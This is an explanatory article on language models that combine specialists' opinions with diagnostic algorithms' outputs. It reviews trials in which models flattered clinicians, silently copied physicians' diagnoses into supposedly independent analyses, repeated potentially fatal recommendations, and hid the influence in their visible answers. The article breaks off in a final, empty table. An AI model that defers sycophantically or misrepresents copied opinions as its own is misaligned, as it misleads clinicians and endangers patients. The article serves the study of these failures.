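# Language model assistants that combine specialists' opinions with the outputs of diagnostic algorithms

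## What it means for a language model to combine expert and algorithmic judgments

Some clinical and experimental systems give a language model two judgments on the same case, one from a human specialist and one from a diagnostic algorithm, and ask for one written conclusion. For example, an image classifier, a program trained on labelled scans to sort new ones, may flag early disease on a patient's chest scan, while the radiologist doubts it and thinks the shadow is an old scar. The model receives both opinions in its prompt, along with the patient's history and blood results, and writes the few lines on which the treating doctor will act. Recommending a biopsy would favour the classifier's judgment over the radiologist's, and recommending another scan in a year would do the reverse. Usually nobody has told the model how much weight to give each opinion.

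A *source* is a person or algorithm that gives the model a judgment about the case. The model's *unaided answer* is its conclusion from the case evidence before it receives any source's judgment. *Implicit weighting* is the influence each source has on the model's conclusion when nobody sets numerical weights. *Explicit weighting* combines the judgments using a stated formula, with weights that a person sets or a program learns from past accuracy.

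### Reporting, explaining and resolving

A language model can use an expert's judgment and an algorithm's output in three different ways. The first is to report both and leave any disagreement to a human. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach, although both opinions come from AI models. When the two models disagree about an image, a radiologist sees both outputs and decides. The disagreements often involved subtle findings, such as early lung opacity, that one model detected and the other missed, so there is a reasonable case for showing both. However, this approach requires a qualified person to be available to review them.

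The language model can also explain, in prose, a probability of disease that a classifier has already computed. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement for Alzheimer's disease in *DiagnoLLM*, but only 45% of the reports cited the key features. A poor explanation doesn't change the probability, because the classifier computes it before the language model writes the report.

The model can also resolve the disagreement itself. A language model that receives judgments from several sources and writes one combined conclusion is an *aggregator*, and the hard questions about weighting, validation and responsibility apply to aggregators. When the sources conflict, the model has to favor one judgment over another, and the reader of the conclusion may never learn that there was a dispute. A firm answer doesn't show that the sources agreed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*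 (2026) found that six models, among them GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same decision on every repeat in at least three quarters of cases. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much a panel of physicians disagreed.

In practice, summarizing judgments can overlap with weighing them. A model that opens its summary with the classifier's probability and puts the radiologist's doubt in a subordinate clause is already giving the classifier more weight.

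Most direct evidence on aggregators is medical or experimental. For example, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) used heart disease and criminal reoffending as tasks in a betting experiment. There is less direct evidence from law and finance.

### What a flag and a doubt are worth

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the disease, or 100 in every 1,000. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 90 of the 100 ill patients, but it also flags 180 of the 900 healthy ones. So only 90 of the 270 flagged patients, or 33%, are ill.

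The *likelihood ratio* packs both figures into one. It compares how often a result occurs among the ill with how often it occurs among the healthy: for the classifier's flag, 90% against 20%, or 4.5. Its use is that it multiplies the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds of illness before the flag are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4.5 gives 1 to 2, the same 33%. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, an identical flag would put the probability of illness at 82%, so interpreting a flag requires knowing which population the patient came from.

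Suppose the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The likelihood ratio is then 80% / 10%, or 8, when the radiologist reports disease, and 20% / 90%, or about 0.22, when the radiologist clears the patient. If the radiologist and the classifier make their errors independently, a patient whom the classifier flags but the radiologist clears has a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5 × 0.22, or about 1, so the probability of disease returns to the initial 10%. The two findings also cancel when the radiologist suspects disease and the classifier does not.

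*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated source's claims at 80% come true about 80% of the time. A classifier can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it assigns a probability of 0.83 to patients of whom only half are ill. A radiologist who writes "probably an old scar" gives no numerical probability. A language model that combines the two must estimate how strong each statement is as evidence, and this estimate is a guess unless the prompt includes each source's track record.

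### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists were arguing about how to combine evidence long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgment with a statistical formula. The formula did as well or better in every study, although many of the formulas were far from optimal. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that gave every predictor equal weight beat the experts. He argued that people are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them.

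The comparison between algorithms and clinicians looks less one-sided in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found such rules "rarely superior to clinical judgment". There was generally a trade-off between missing fewer diagnoses and clearing more patients. However, the studies it covers tested rules on their own, and a clinician who uses a rule as an aid may do better or worse than the rule or a clinician alone.

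A language model that combines a clinician's judgment with a formula's output fits neither side of the old comparison between clinicians and formulas, because it takes both as inputs. It combines them by a process that nobody has written down, whereas Meehl and Dawes wanted a formula to do that step.

Researchers can still measure that process from outside. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers before and after an outside message proposed one of them. They describe the shift roughly as

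log (final odds) = *w* × log (initial odds) + *t*

The odds compare the proposed answer with some alternative, *t* is the shift due to the message, and *w* is the weight that the model's own earlier view keeps. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, requires *w* to be 1. On arithmetic problems, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model measured. At a weight of 0.5, a model that began at 9 to 1 against a proposed answer drops to 3 to 1 against it even before *t* is added. The weight also differed depending on whether the same value appeared in a user's sentence or a tool's output. Arithmetic differs greatly from radiology, but these results make it hard to assume that a model combining judgments weighs them as a statistician would.

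### One opinion, counted twice

The classifier flags 270 patients, of whom 90 are ill and 180 are healthy. An independent radiologist calls disease in 72 of the ill patients and 18 of the healthy ones. Of the 90 patients whom both the classifier and the radiologist identify as having the disease, 72 are ill, or 80%.

If the radiologist instead saw the flag on the screen and simply went along with it, the two would have agreed in all 270 cases, whether the patient was ill or healthy. The agreement therefore adds no evidence, and the correct figure is still 33%. Reporting 80% would be *double counting*, which means treating two judgments as separate evidence when one was formed after seeing the other. The prompt may be identical whether or not the radiologist saw the flag first, so an aggregator that receives only two agreeing opinions cannot distinguish the two situations.

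Real radiologists probably fall somewhere between always repeating the algorithm's flag and always judging independently. The middle row below is for a hypothetical radiologist who repeats the flag half the time and judges independently otherwise.

| How the radiologist forms an opinion on a flagged scan | Probability of disease if the radiologist agrees | Probability of disease if the radiologist disagrees |
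|---|---|---|
| Independently of the flag | 80% | 10% |
| Repeats the flag half the time | 45% | 10% |
| Always repeats the flag | 33% | Does not occur |

If a radiologist defers to the algorithm half the time, their agreement with its flag loses most of its value as evidence, but their disagreement remains just as informative because they cannot have copied a flag they disagree with.

Keeping the flag off the screen does not guarantee independence either. A scar that looks like a tumour can fool the classifier and the radiologist for the same reason. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources whose errors follow a bell curve: *k* sources whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth

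*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Two opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a third.

One remedy for double-counting is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on synthetic problems with an exact right answer. Each problem had two sources that issued three reports apiece, every report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt disclosed how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and the mean squared distance of their answers from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Almost all of that error came from the rule itself, so both models must have been nearly exact without it. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when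 they were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, but its answers still improved.

So the strongest models can do the calculation if someone tells them how strongly the judgments depend on each other. Hospitals seldom have that number, but they could supply provenance, meaning a note of who saw what before giving an opinion. Models differ in whether they use it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news reports about invented people. Going from one report to three reprints raised the share of falsehoods that two small models accepted, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Both ignored a note that the reprints all came from one source, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account.

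A language model can recognise that two opinions share an origin and still fail to discount for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from the same clinical trial, even though they could identify the common trial. Kawada and Kellis found a starker gap of this kind on logic problems, where models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it adopted that answer 93 to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. A model's statement that two opinions overlap is therefore weak evidence that its conclusion allows for the overlap.

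The number of clinicians who favor a diagnosis also affects a model's answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave models a complete set of clinical findings and then described a panel of five clinicians split between the correct diagnosis and a wrong one. As the number of clinicians behind the correct diagnosis rose from one to four, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 90.0%, although the findings about the patient stayed the same. Giving weight to the count is sensible if the five clinicians examined the patient separately, but a mistake if four of them copied the first.

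### Sycophancy

A specialist's opinion can also sway a model for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with a user's views at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested and traced it partly to training on human ratings, since raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports a medical case in which the model Gemma-3-27B initially ranked the correct diagnosis first. After a simulated patient professed belief in "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up, the model moved that disease to the top of its list within one turn.

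Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement, in which a model endorses a claim that calls for correction or qualification. Their results also suggest that human ratings contribute less to sycophancy than might be expected. In three large collections of ratings, the preferred answer was only slightly more agreeable than its rival, and much of that preference fell on cases where agreeing was right. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This matters when an assistant combines a specialist's opinion with a classifier's output, because the specialist, unlike the classifier, is often also the user who types the prompt.

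The definition is harder to apply to a radiologist than to a patient with an invented disease. A radiologist whose positive calls have a likelihood ratio of 8 should considerably change the model's conclusion, and ignoring that opinion would be a different mistake. Fang and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of status. After each model had given its diagnosis, they presented the same wrong alternative as the view of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. All seven models had lower final accuracy with the clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. When they changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours.

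Most of the seven models were small or already dated. A careful reasoner would also show some of that gap, since clinicians are right about diagnoses more often than neighbours are. The advice in this comparison was always wrong, so the results can show that the models give more weight to advice labelled as a clinician's, but not whether they give it too much. Judging that also requires seeing how the same models respond when the clinician is right.

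## How a physician's opinion changes the model's diagnosis: a trial and its follow-up

A randomized trial with 70 physicians and a follow-up simulation study cover cases where the clinician is right and cases where the clinician is wrong. In both studies, what the model presented as independent analysis included diagnoses that the clinician had proposed.

### The trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built an assistant from OpenAI's GPT-4 using a long prompt and no further training. They instructed the model to analyse a case by itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and write a synthesis of the two as a table. Each row held a candidate diagnosis, a label for who had proposed it (the physician, the model or both) and a short critique of the evidence. GPT-4 therefore acted as an aggregator, but the physician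 could question it before giving a final answer and could overrule its conclusion.

The physicians were 39 residents and 31 attendings, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have been trained on them. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to an AI-first arm and 43 to an AI-second arm. Physicians in the AI-first arm pasted in the case and could read the model's analysis before forming their own. Those in the AI-second arm first worked with ordinary references such as UpToDate, PubMed and Google, and wrote down an answer. They then pasted the case and their answer into the system, read the result, and kept or revised what they had written. The AI-first arm completed 108 cases and the AI-second arm completed 146, for a total of 254.

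Board-certified physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Of the 19 possible points, 15 were for listing three plausible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the final diagnoses were right.

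Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they consulted the model second, and 85% when they consulted it first. Both gains over 75% were statistically significant. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the four actionable points alone, physicians who consulted the model first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

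The model alone scored slightly higher than either group, but its score is reported in two ways. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), gives 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The journal version repeats both numbers and adds a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably that median rounded up and the 87% is the average. The physicians' scores are also averages, so they should be compared with the 87%. That figure is based on only 30 answers, five for each case, and the difference between the model and the physicians who used it was not significant. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of such collaboration and similarly found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

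An earlier trial gave physicians plain access to a language model on the same cases, and their scores did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned workflow for the better result, but their physicians also had more practice with such tools. About 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of the earlier group.

Two features of the design limit what the scores show about combining opinions. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the AI-second physicians, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from looking at the case again. The graders scored the physicians' final answers, not the synthesis. The trial is good evidence that the system helped physicians on written cases, but it doesn't show whether the model's combined view was more accurate than either the model's or the physician's view alone.

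### Copying in the "independent" analysis

After physicians in the AI-second arm consulted the system, their score on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the decreases were one point out of four, and the other was two points. This is a good result on average, but a hospital would also want to know how the 12 decreases might have affected patients, which can't be determined from written cases.

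The model also failed at the job it had. In 10% of the AI-second cases, it never displayed the synthesis that the prompt required. It gave different physicians different diagnoses for an identical case. In one session it stated that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever, and withdrew the claim when the physician objected. (The usual threshold is 100.4 °F.)

A less visible failure was that the model's independent list often resembled the physician's when physicians submitted their own answers with the case. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed this in the transcripts, and the team then compared 58 sessions, 29 from each arm, drawn from two of the six cases. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of the AI-second sessions, compared with 3% of the AI-first sessions, where the model had not seen any physician's answer. For recommended next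 steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The AI-first figures estimate the overlap expected by coincidence, since a competent model and a competent physician will often come up with the same diagnoses and plans. The overlap beyond that is *content steering*, in which the model's supposedly independent analysis includes a clinician's diagnoses or plans more often than it would have if the model had not seen them.

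To prevent this, the prompt instructed the model to do its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input information". But the physician's answer was already in the text that the model received, and a language model computes every word it writes from all of that text. The instruction could change the order in which the model wrote things down, but it could not keep the physician's answer out of the computation behind the model's analysis.

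Content steering is harder to notice than sycophancy. A physician can see that a model is agreeing and discount the agreement, but a diagnosis copied from the physician without acknowledgment looks like an independent second opinion. The trial's synthesis table would have labeled such a diagnosis "both". The physician's opinion is then counted twice, as an algorithm's is when a radiologist goes along with the flag on the screen. The physicians had little reason to suspect this, and at least 96% in each arm agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists.

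The comparison is small, and the researchers thought of it only after the trial. Overlap is also not necessarily an error. If the physician was right, copying did not make the model's list less accurate, though it made the list worthless as confirmation. To find out how often copying does harm, researchers had to control whether the physician was right.

### Expert input and misleading input

Several of the trial's researchers did this in a follow-up study, using 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. In these records, specialists reason through difficult real cases. The researchers cut each record off before the specialists' discussion and gave it to 21 configurations of eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. They tested several of the models at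 more than one setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

Each configuration analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received expert input, which listed the diagnoses that the journal's specialists had considered, including the correct one, and the tests that led them to it. In the third, the input was misleading. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the tests with steps an inexperienced clinician might plausibly recommend. In the second and third conditions, the prompt included an instruction not to mimic the clinician input.

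With expert input, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading input made it appear significantly less often in 14 configurations, with a mean loss of 5.4 points.

The difference doesn't establish that the models could tell good advice from bad, because in this test copying an expert could raise a model's score a lot, while copying a mistaken clinician did fairly little harm. The expert list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a program that just copied it would have scored close to 100%. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis but added no new wrong one in its place, so copying from it lowered a model's score only if the model also dropped a correct diagnosis it would otherwise have listed.

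The models copied from the expert input. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 65.8% before the models saw it to 93.5% afterwards, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. But the models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often in all 21 configurations, which suggests that they did some sorting of the diagnoses as well as copying.

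Part of the gain may come from the model recognising the right diagnosis when it sees it, rather than copying it or working it out from scratch. Fang and colleagues, who compared advice from clinicians and neighbours, ran a relevant control. GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% when clinicians proposed only a wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% when the message named both the wrong and the right diagnosis without indicating how many clinicians supported each. The second message contained no more evidence about the patient and no reason to prefer either diagnosis. Seeing the right one was enough to raise the score, probably because it is easier to recognise a diagnosis than to think of it. An expert's list may help a model in the same way, by supplying candidates.

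The follow-up also replayed the original trial through GPT-4o, using 92 answers that physicians had written. In 25 of them, the physician had missed the correct diagnosis. On one case, GPT-4o alone listed the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs, but in only 2.2% after reading the wrong answers of nine physicians. On a second case, the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and on the three other cases with wrong answers it stayed at 100%. These errors are more realistic than a list with one line deleted. They show that an average loss of 5.4 points is a poor guide to any particular patient, because a physician's mistake may have no effect on most cases and still make the model miss the diagnosis on one.

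### Harmful recommendations

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that could have harmed the patient. A physician graded each one on a World Health Organization scale from mild harm to death, and a second physician checked a subset. The researchers then counted how many of the steps reappeared in the models' recommendations.

| Severity of possible harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
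|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The figures are averages over the 21 configurations and include any steps that a model would have proposed without prompting. Models repeated the most dangerous advice least often, so they were not copying advice indiscriminately, but almost a third of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one run.

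Configurations also varied widely around these averages. Ten did not repeat any potentially fatal step in more than half of their runs, but GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of these steps that often, and Llama 3.3 repeated 33.3%. The percentages for potentially fatal steps are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were only 27 such steps. If so, each step changes a model's figure by almost four percentage points.

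### Models that yield and models that don't

In a further experiment, each model chose the most likely diagnosis from its own list, and the simulated clinician then argued for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise for a wrong diagnosis that the journal's specialists had found hard to dismiss. In either case, the clinician gave five supporting points that fitted the case.

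A model can fail this test in two ways. In a *missed correction*, the model's answer is wrong and stays wrong even though the source is right. In a *harmful acceptance*, the model's answer is right but becomes wrong after the model sees the source's wrong answer. These terms are slightly loose here because many of the models had already seen the expert's list, so their starting answers were not strictly unaided.

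| Model | Missed corrections, when the model began wrong | Harmful acceptances, when the model began right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, Instruct version | 6.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 13.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 72.5–73.7% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B, Thinking version | 88.1% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o accepted every correct argument and nearly every wrong one, so its final diagnosis was in effect the physician's. GPT-5 with reasoning almost always kept a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the corrections it needed. Neither model can both catch a physician's errors and use a physician's corrections.

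Which failure costs more depends on the physician. Suppose that the model and the physician disagree, that exactly one of them is right, and that the physician is right in a share *q* of these disputes. The share of disputes that end with the right answer is

*q* × (1 − missed corrections) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − harmful acceptances)

If the physician is right in 70% of the disputes, the rates above imply that the final diagnosis is correct in 71% of them with GPT-4o, 77% with GPT-5 without reasoning and 47% with GPT-5 with the most reasoning. If the physician is right in only 30%, the figures are 32%, 64% and 74%. The two GPT-5 settings are equally accurate when the physician is right about 40% of the time. That threshold would be different in practice, because the rates come from polished arguments on unusually hard cases. Choosing the better setting still requires knowing how often the physicians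 who will use it are right when they disagree with the model.

In 20 of the 21 configurations, models adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the findings contradicted or that only a novice would suggest. The exception was Llama 3.3, which accepted nearly everything. GPT-4o followed the pattern but still replaced a correct diagnosis with a novice's suggestion 78.5% of the time.

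Supporting reasons had less predictable effects. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician just asserted it. A careful colleague would behave roughly the same way, since reasons are a kind of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, abandoning the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that the Claude models may examine reasons critically when given them but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

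Models that abandon a correct diagnosis usually give a wrong one instead of abstaining. Fang and colleagues let models abstain both before and after receiving wrong advice. When the advice came from experienced clinicians, GPT-5-mini changed 116 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and 43 to abstentions. In 88% of the 116, the new diagnosis was the one the clinicians had proposed. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medicine, changed 320 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, 97% of which matched the advice. Medical training did not protect models in this comparison. On two of the five sets of cases, the accuracy lost to a clinician's wrong advice, relative to that lost to a neighbour's, was greater for all four medical models than for any of the three general-purpose models.

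### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask for the model's answer before it sees the physician's. The physician's opinion then can't influence the first answer, and a stored copy lets anyone check later whether the model's answer changed and in which direction. However, the model's answer can now influence the physician. Everett and colleagues point to earlier radiology studies in which people anchored on an algorithm's finding when they saw it before making their own assessment. This did no obvious harm in the trial's AI-first group, but GPT-4 scored well above physicians working without it, so following it was usually a good idea. The same order could do harm on cases where the model is weak.

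With AI-first, the physician's opinion also stops being independent evidence. If independence matters, the physician and the model should each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. The AI-second arm could have worked this way if physicians had pasted in the case alone and added their answers later. Six physicians departed from the instructions, and some of them pasted in only the case, which accidentally let the model consider it without seeing their opinions first. Answering first preserves a record of the model's independent answer, but the model must still read both answers to combine them, and the physician's can sway it at that point.

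A second remedy is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. The follow-up tested three versions of this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One placed a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input, one described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and one did both. Without these warnings, misleading input cut the share of GPT-5's lists that contained the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. All three eliminated this drop, and none reduced the benefit of expert input.

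The effect on harmful advice was more mixed. Averaged over the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, but the share for potentially fatal steps hardly changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 remained the worst of the three. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once before the change and between 37.0% and 51.9% after it, so one version of the wording may have increased the repetition. The wording also did little to move the right diagnosis back to first place in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash. It helped somewhat in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, given misleading input, put the right diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs before the change and in 40.3% to 43.0% after it, still less often than when it saw only the case.

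The experiment added the same expression of doubt to both good and bad input. A hospital that did this would misrepresent confident physicians as unsure, and the doubt would carry no information about the case. The researchers propose a better approach, in which the interface asks clinicians how sure they are and passes on their answers. This would help only to the extent that clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong, which the experiment did not examine.

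The third remedy is more reasoning. As the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from none to high, misleading input did less damage at each step. The pattern was less regular for the Claude models, and a very small reasoning budget left them more vulnerable than no reasoning. In the argument test, however, GPT-5's rate of missed corrections rose from 13.6% to 73.7% as its harmful acceptances fell. Reasoning made GPT-5 more accurate on its own and harder to influence, but it made the physician's input less useful in the cases where the model needed it. More reasoning also takes more time and money.

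The last remedy is to run the model many times on the same case and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. The right-hand column of the table of harmful steps shows the results of this filter over 20 runs. Potentially fatal steps fall from 32.1% to 5.3%, a reduction of 83.5%. A hospital that would otherwise run the model once would benefit less, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared in any of the 20 runs, and a single run would contain only some of them.

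The filter also removes good advice. The researchers applied it to 214 helpful steps from the expert input and found that it kept 73.1% on average and discarded 20.5%. The models had never repeated the remaining 6.4%. GPT-4o kept 95.8% of the helpful steps, but it was also one of the two models that kept the most harmful ones. The Gemini models resisted harmful steps best but kept little more than half of the helpful ones. A majority vote can remove advice that a model repeats by chance but not advice it repeats every time, and changing the threshold can't make a model that copies indiscriminately distinguish good advice from bad.

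### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in these two studies, including GPT-4o, the GPT-5 family, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, so the exact percentages describe systems a hospital would no longer choose. Nobody appears to have repeated the follow-up's full design on the current generation, but there are related tests of models released in between.

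The largest study is *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). It tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, on 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions, with and without an added misleading sentence. GPT-5.4 answered 78.1% correctly without the sentence. When the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, accuracy fell to 65.3%. When it was a bare statement that the wrong option was correct, accuracy fell to 44.0%. Two smaller models with openly available weights were also misled more often by the bare statement than by the fabricated claim.

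The sentence's effect depended heavily on its supposed source. A bare statement credited to an authority, such as a clinical guideline or an attending physician, raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points. An identical statement credited to the patient raised it by 4. This fits the earlier comparison, in which clinicians had more influence than neighbours. GPT-5.4 was therefore giving some sources much less weight than others, rather than adopting any answer that appeared in its prompt.

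These results seem hard to reconcile with the tendency of GPT-5 with reasoning to keep its diagnosis, since GPT-5.4 was also reasoning, at a medium setting, and chose the suggested wrong option 48.6% of the time. The order of events may explain some of the difference. GPT-5 had already given a diagnosis when the clinician began to argue, whereas GPT-5.4 received the misleading sentence together with the question. If the order does matter, that is a further reason to collect the model's answer first. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a sentence such as "The correct answer is D" after an exam question looks like part of the exam, unlike a physician's list of possible diagnoses.

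Fang and colleagues ran smaller checks on two newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 68% of 50 cases after clinicians proposed only a wrong diagnosis. With a panel of five, its accuracy was 62% when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis and 96% when four did. When four of five clinicians were wrong, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases if a single sentence summarised the panel and in 63.8% if each clinician gave a separate statement. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini. For some models, it may be worth passing on each opinion separately instead of giving a tally.

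Readers of a newer model's answer are still unlikely to notice the influence. On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the visible answers mentioned the misleading sentence. GPT-5.4 didn't mention the bare statement 87% of the time, and 61% of the answers that left it out had adopted the wrong option. The researchers then had another language model look for answers swayed by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of clean answers, it caught at most 32% of the swayed ones from the visible text. It caught 78% when it was given an open model's full written reasoning and the signs to look for. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a hospital that uses the model can check only the visible answer.

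## Whether the model follows the human or the algorithm

The trial and its follow-up gave models only a clinician's opinion. Two other experiments compared the influence of human experts with that of algorithms, and their results seem to conflict. In a betting experiment, models favoured algorithms over experts, often even when the expert had the better record. In an audit of medical imaging, most models were far more likely to abandon a correct answer in response to a radiologist's statement than to a tool's output.

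### Ratings and bets

In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in two ways. They first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane and recommending music. They gave no information about how well either performed. All eight models rated the humans higher on average, by 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap widened when the researchers wrote "LLM agent" instead of "algorithm", and narrowed when they described the algorithm as an expert too.

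For the bets, each prompt listed ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes. The model then had to bet $100 on one of the two for a new case that it could not see. The researchers randomly assigned one predictor an accuracy of 90% and the other 50%. Without a prior reason to favour either, if one gets nine out of ten right and the other five, the predictor with nine is about 97% likely to be the better one.

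A model that followed the records would have bet on the algorithm half the time, but the eight models together bet on it in 69.6% of trials about criminal reoffending and 52.8% of trials about heart disease. The models chose neither predictor in 12.6% of the heart-disease trials, so about 60% of the bets they placed there went to the algorithm. When the researchers relabelled both predictors as algorithms in two of the tasks, the models together showed no consistent preference, so the human label seems to have caused the preference for the algorithm.

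Bo and colleagues also fitted a regression to the bets. For a typical task, its coefficients imply the following chances that a model bet on the predictor with the better record.

| Models | When the algorithm was better | When the human was better |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, smaller | 78% | 31% |
| Mid-2024, larger | 97% | 68% |
| January 2026, smaller | 98% | 93% |
| January 2026, larger | 99.6% | 96% |

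In 2024, the smaller models did worse than chance when the human was better than the algorithm. Poor counting alone would not explain this, because it would hurt humans and algorithms equally.

The January 2026 rows come from a rerun on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The remaining tilt towards algorithms in the bets was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). The ratings had favoured humans in 2024, but in the rerun all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. The average gap in ratings was close to zero, and only GPT-5's was statistically significant, in favour of the algorithm. The 2026 models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, whereas the 2024 models had favoured them only in their bets.

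The researchers attribute the better bets to improved mathematical reasoning, which lets the newer models work out from the examples whether the human or the algorithm was more accurate. A hospital can't count on that improvement if its prompt contains no record of how accurate each has been.

### A false finding from a tool or a radiologist

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models as agents, meaning language models that can call other programs as tools. Each model answered 20 yes/no questions about radiology images, first from the image alone and then again after receiving a false finding that stated the reverse of the truth. In one condition, the finding came back as structured data from an image-analysis tool that the model had called. In the other, a message in the conversation quoted it as a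 radiologist's statement.

The researchers counted only the cases in which the first answer was right, so every change below is a harmful acceptance.

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the radiologist's false finding | p-value, adjusted for four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
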